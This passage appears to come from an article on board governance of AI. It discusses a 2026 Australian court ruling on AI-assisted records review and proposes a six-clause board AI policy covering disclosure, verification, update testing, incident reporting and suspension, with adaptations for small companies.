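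*Rogers v McDonald's Australia Ltd (AI-use)* (Lee, 2026) is a class action over allegedly unpaid work by restaurant managers before and after their shifts. The pay and roster records are scattered across many systems, and the court heard that sorting such records in earlier cases had cost "vast" sums. Justice Lee, who also decided *Bekier*, therefore ordered the two sides to discuss, with expert help, whether AI could do some of this work before mediation and trial.

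He wrote that any technological process adopted "in this proceeding" would have to keep its results traceable to the original records, let people test and correct them, protect privileged and confidential material, and remain under human supervision. He did not choose a tool or approve a procedure. The parties had until 6 November to report back. Clifford Chance (2026) suggests in a separate note that other courts may find the approach useful for managing litigation. The ruling does not concern directors' duties or bind boards.

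The four conditions are still sensible for a board, particularly when AI summarises or searches its papers. A director can trace an interest rate to the loan agreement, but a claim that the debt is manageable is harder to trace because no document settles it. Justice Lee wanted technology to do work that needs no human judgment, so his conditions suit work on the board pack better than a recommendation on the takeover.

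Boards also lack a safeguard that lawsuits have, which is an opposing side. In a lawsuit, if AI understates the hours that managers worked, the managers' lawyers have every reason to find the error. At Tarnbrook, everyone in the room may want the takeover to go ahead. The ruling calls for an expert agreed by both sides, and the company could similarly have the audit committee approve any assessor whom the managers propose.

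### A board AI policy, clause by clause

The formal AI policy that Justice Lee recommended in *Bekier* has to cover directors as well as employees, because directors may use their own devices and accounts, as National Law Review points out. Tarnbrook's board could adopt six clauses of its own.

> **1. Permitted uses.** Directors may use the board's AI tool to search, summarise and question board papers and to look for weaknesses in proposals. They must not put company information into any other AI tool. Recording and AI note-taking stay off during legal advice, whistleblowing reports and discussions of named employees.

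Clifford Chance suggests banning or restricting AI functions at meetings for certain subjects, including takeovers. That is reasonable for AI that records meetings. But if Tarnbrook extended the ban to meeting preparation, directors couldn't use the tool for the decision with the most papers to search.

> **2. Disclosure.** A director who quotes an AI answer, or bases a vote partly on one, tells the other directors before the vote, including a vote by email. Managers state in each paper where AI supplied the analysis.

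The National Law Review playbook would require disclosure whenever AI "materially influences" a director's questions, recommendation, risk assessment or vote. That standard is hard to apply to a director who gets ten questions from an AI and asks two of them. Tarnbrook's wording is narrower but easier to obey.

Disclosure also stops the board from counting one opinion several times. If five directors raise the same worry after asking the same tool, the chair may mistake this for broad agreement. The clause covers votes by email because boards make important decisions that way. In 2017 and 2018, for example, Star's managers asked its board to approve higher credit limits for two junket operators by circular resolution, which doesn't require a meeting.

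> **3. Checks before a decision.** The company secretary checks the claims on which the decision depends against the source documents at least one day before the vote. If the checks are incomplete, the board postpones the decision or makes it without the AI's analysis.

Without the last sentence, people would skip the checks whenever a deal was urgent. Postponing is better when the deal allows it, since directors can't easily forget an answer they have read.

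> **4. Review after an update.** After any change to the model or the system prompt, the company secretary runs internal audit's test questions. Directors do not use the new version for decisions until the audit committee's chair approves it.

An annual review would be too slow because, as the German commission notes, some AI systems now change significantly within months. If the vendor changes the model two days before a meeting, Tarnbrook may have to do without the tool, unless its contract lets it stay on the old version for a while.

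> **5. Incidents.** Anyone who puts company information into an unapproved tool, or finds a serious error in an answer the board relied on, tells the general counsel the same day, or the audit committee's chair if the incident involves the general counsel. The company does not punish anyone for reporting promptly and honestly.

The security team then deals with the leak, while the general counsel considers whether the company must preserve evidence or notify anyone. An error found after a vote should also go to the chair, because the board may still have time to reconsider. For example, if somebody discovers the wrong interest rate before the company signs the takeover contract, the board can easily vote again.

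> **6. Suspension.** The chair, the company secretary and the head of security can each suspend the tool immediately. Whoever does so must tell the audit committee why within a day, and only the committee can restore it.

Only five of Dotto's 73 respondents had a formal policy for shutting AI down. Tarnbrook's clause makes the tool easy to stop and harder to restart. The one-day limit is there because someone might suspend the tool to avoid an awkward question. The company secretary should also list recent decisions that relied on the tool, since switching it off does nothing about advice the board has already followed.

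### A bank and a three-director company

King V says organisations should adapt its practices to their size, complexity, ownership and effect on others. A listed bank is large, complex and widely owned, and its decisions affect many people, while a private company with three directors may have no company secretary, lawyer or internal auditor.

| | Listed bank | Three-director private company |
|---|---|---|
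| Choosing the tool | A board committee approves it after an independent review | The three directors agree on one business account |
| Testing | Specialists who do not report to the tool's users | One director tries it on a few past decisions |
| Checking claims | The company secretary's staff | A director who did not ask the question |
| Legal questions | The general counsel, with outside lawyers if needed | An outside solicitor, before anyone acts |
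| Independent review | Internal audit every year, with periodic outside assessments | An accountant or solicitor, for unusually large decisions |
| Policy | Detailed rules, including separate ones for committees | One page |

Lanmar, the Australian consultancy whose directors consulted ChatGPT about removing a colleague, had three directors. The bank's testing programme would have helped it little, but an hour with a solicitor before the two directors acted would probably have helped far more. A very small company should therefore keep the row on legal questions even if it drops most of the others.

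A small company should reduce its supervision work by using AI for fewer decisions, not by checking important answers less carefully. It could use the tool freely to draft agendas but consult it on only one or two large decisions a year. The Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney offers a separate AI checklist for directors of smaller businesses and non-profits.

### Do part-time directors have the time and skill?

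Directors already complain that compliance leaves too little time for strategy. BusinessThink's *Why boards need AI agents (before agents need them)* cites Joe Longo, the chair of ASIC, as saying that compliance has grown from 24% to 55% of board time in a decade. An AI policy could easily add to that share.

However, directors need not do most of the extra work themselves. Suppose Tarnbrook's company secretary spends four hours on checks before each of eight meetings and five hours testing each of three updates, and internal audit spends eight hours on the logs, for a total of 55 hours a year. Each director might need an hour of training and 15 minutes per meeting to discuss how the board used AI, or three hours a year. Reading the decisive papers takes much longer, but directors have to do that with or without AI.

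These hours are guesses, and a badly designed tool could take far more. The objection is also stronger for the small company. If its three directors did all 55 hours themselves, each would spend more than 18 hours a year supervising a tool meant to save time.

Directors can delegate the time-consuming parts of supervision more easily than the parts that require skill. Participants in Dotto's discussions disagreed about whether directors need a technical understanding of AI or can rely on experts and sound controls. IT-Online's *AI in the boardroom* (2026) quotes Elani Vogel, a South African forensics manager, who suggests having human experts interpret and validate the AI's output before directors consider it.

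Vogel's suggestion works well for directors who can't tell when a model is likely to be wrong, provided the experts don't work for the manager whose proposal they are checking. It doesn't help a director who lacks the time or ability to understand the proposal. An expert can confirm that the lender may demand early repayment after a bad year, but each Tarnbrook director still has to decide whether the company should take that risk.
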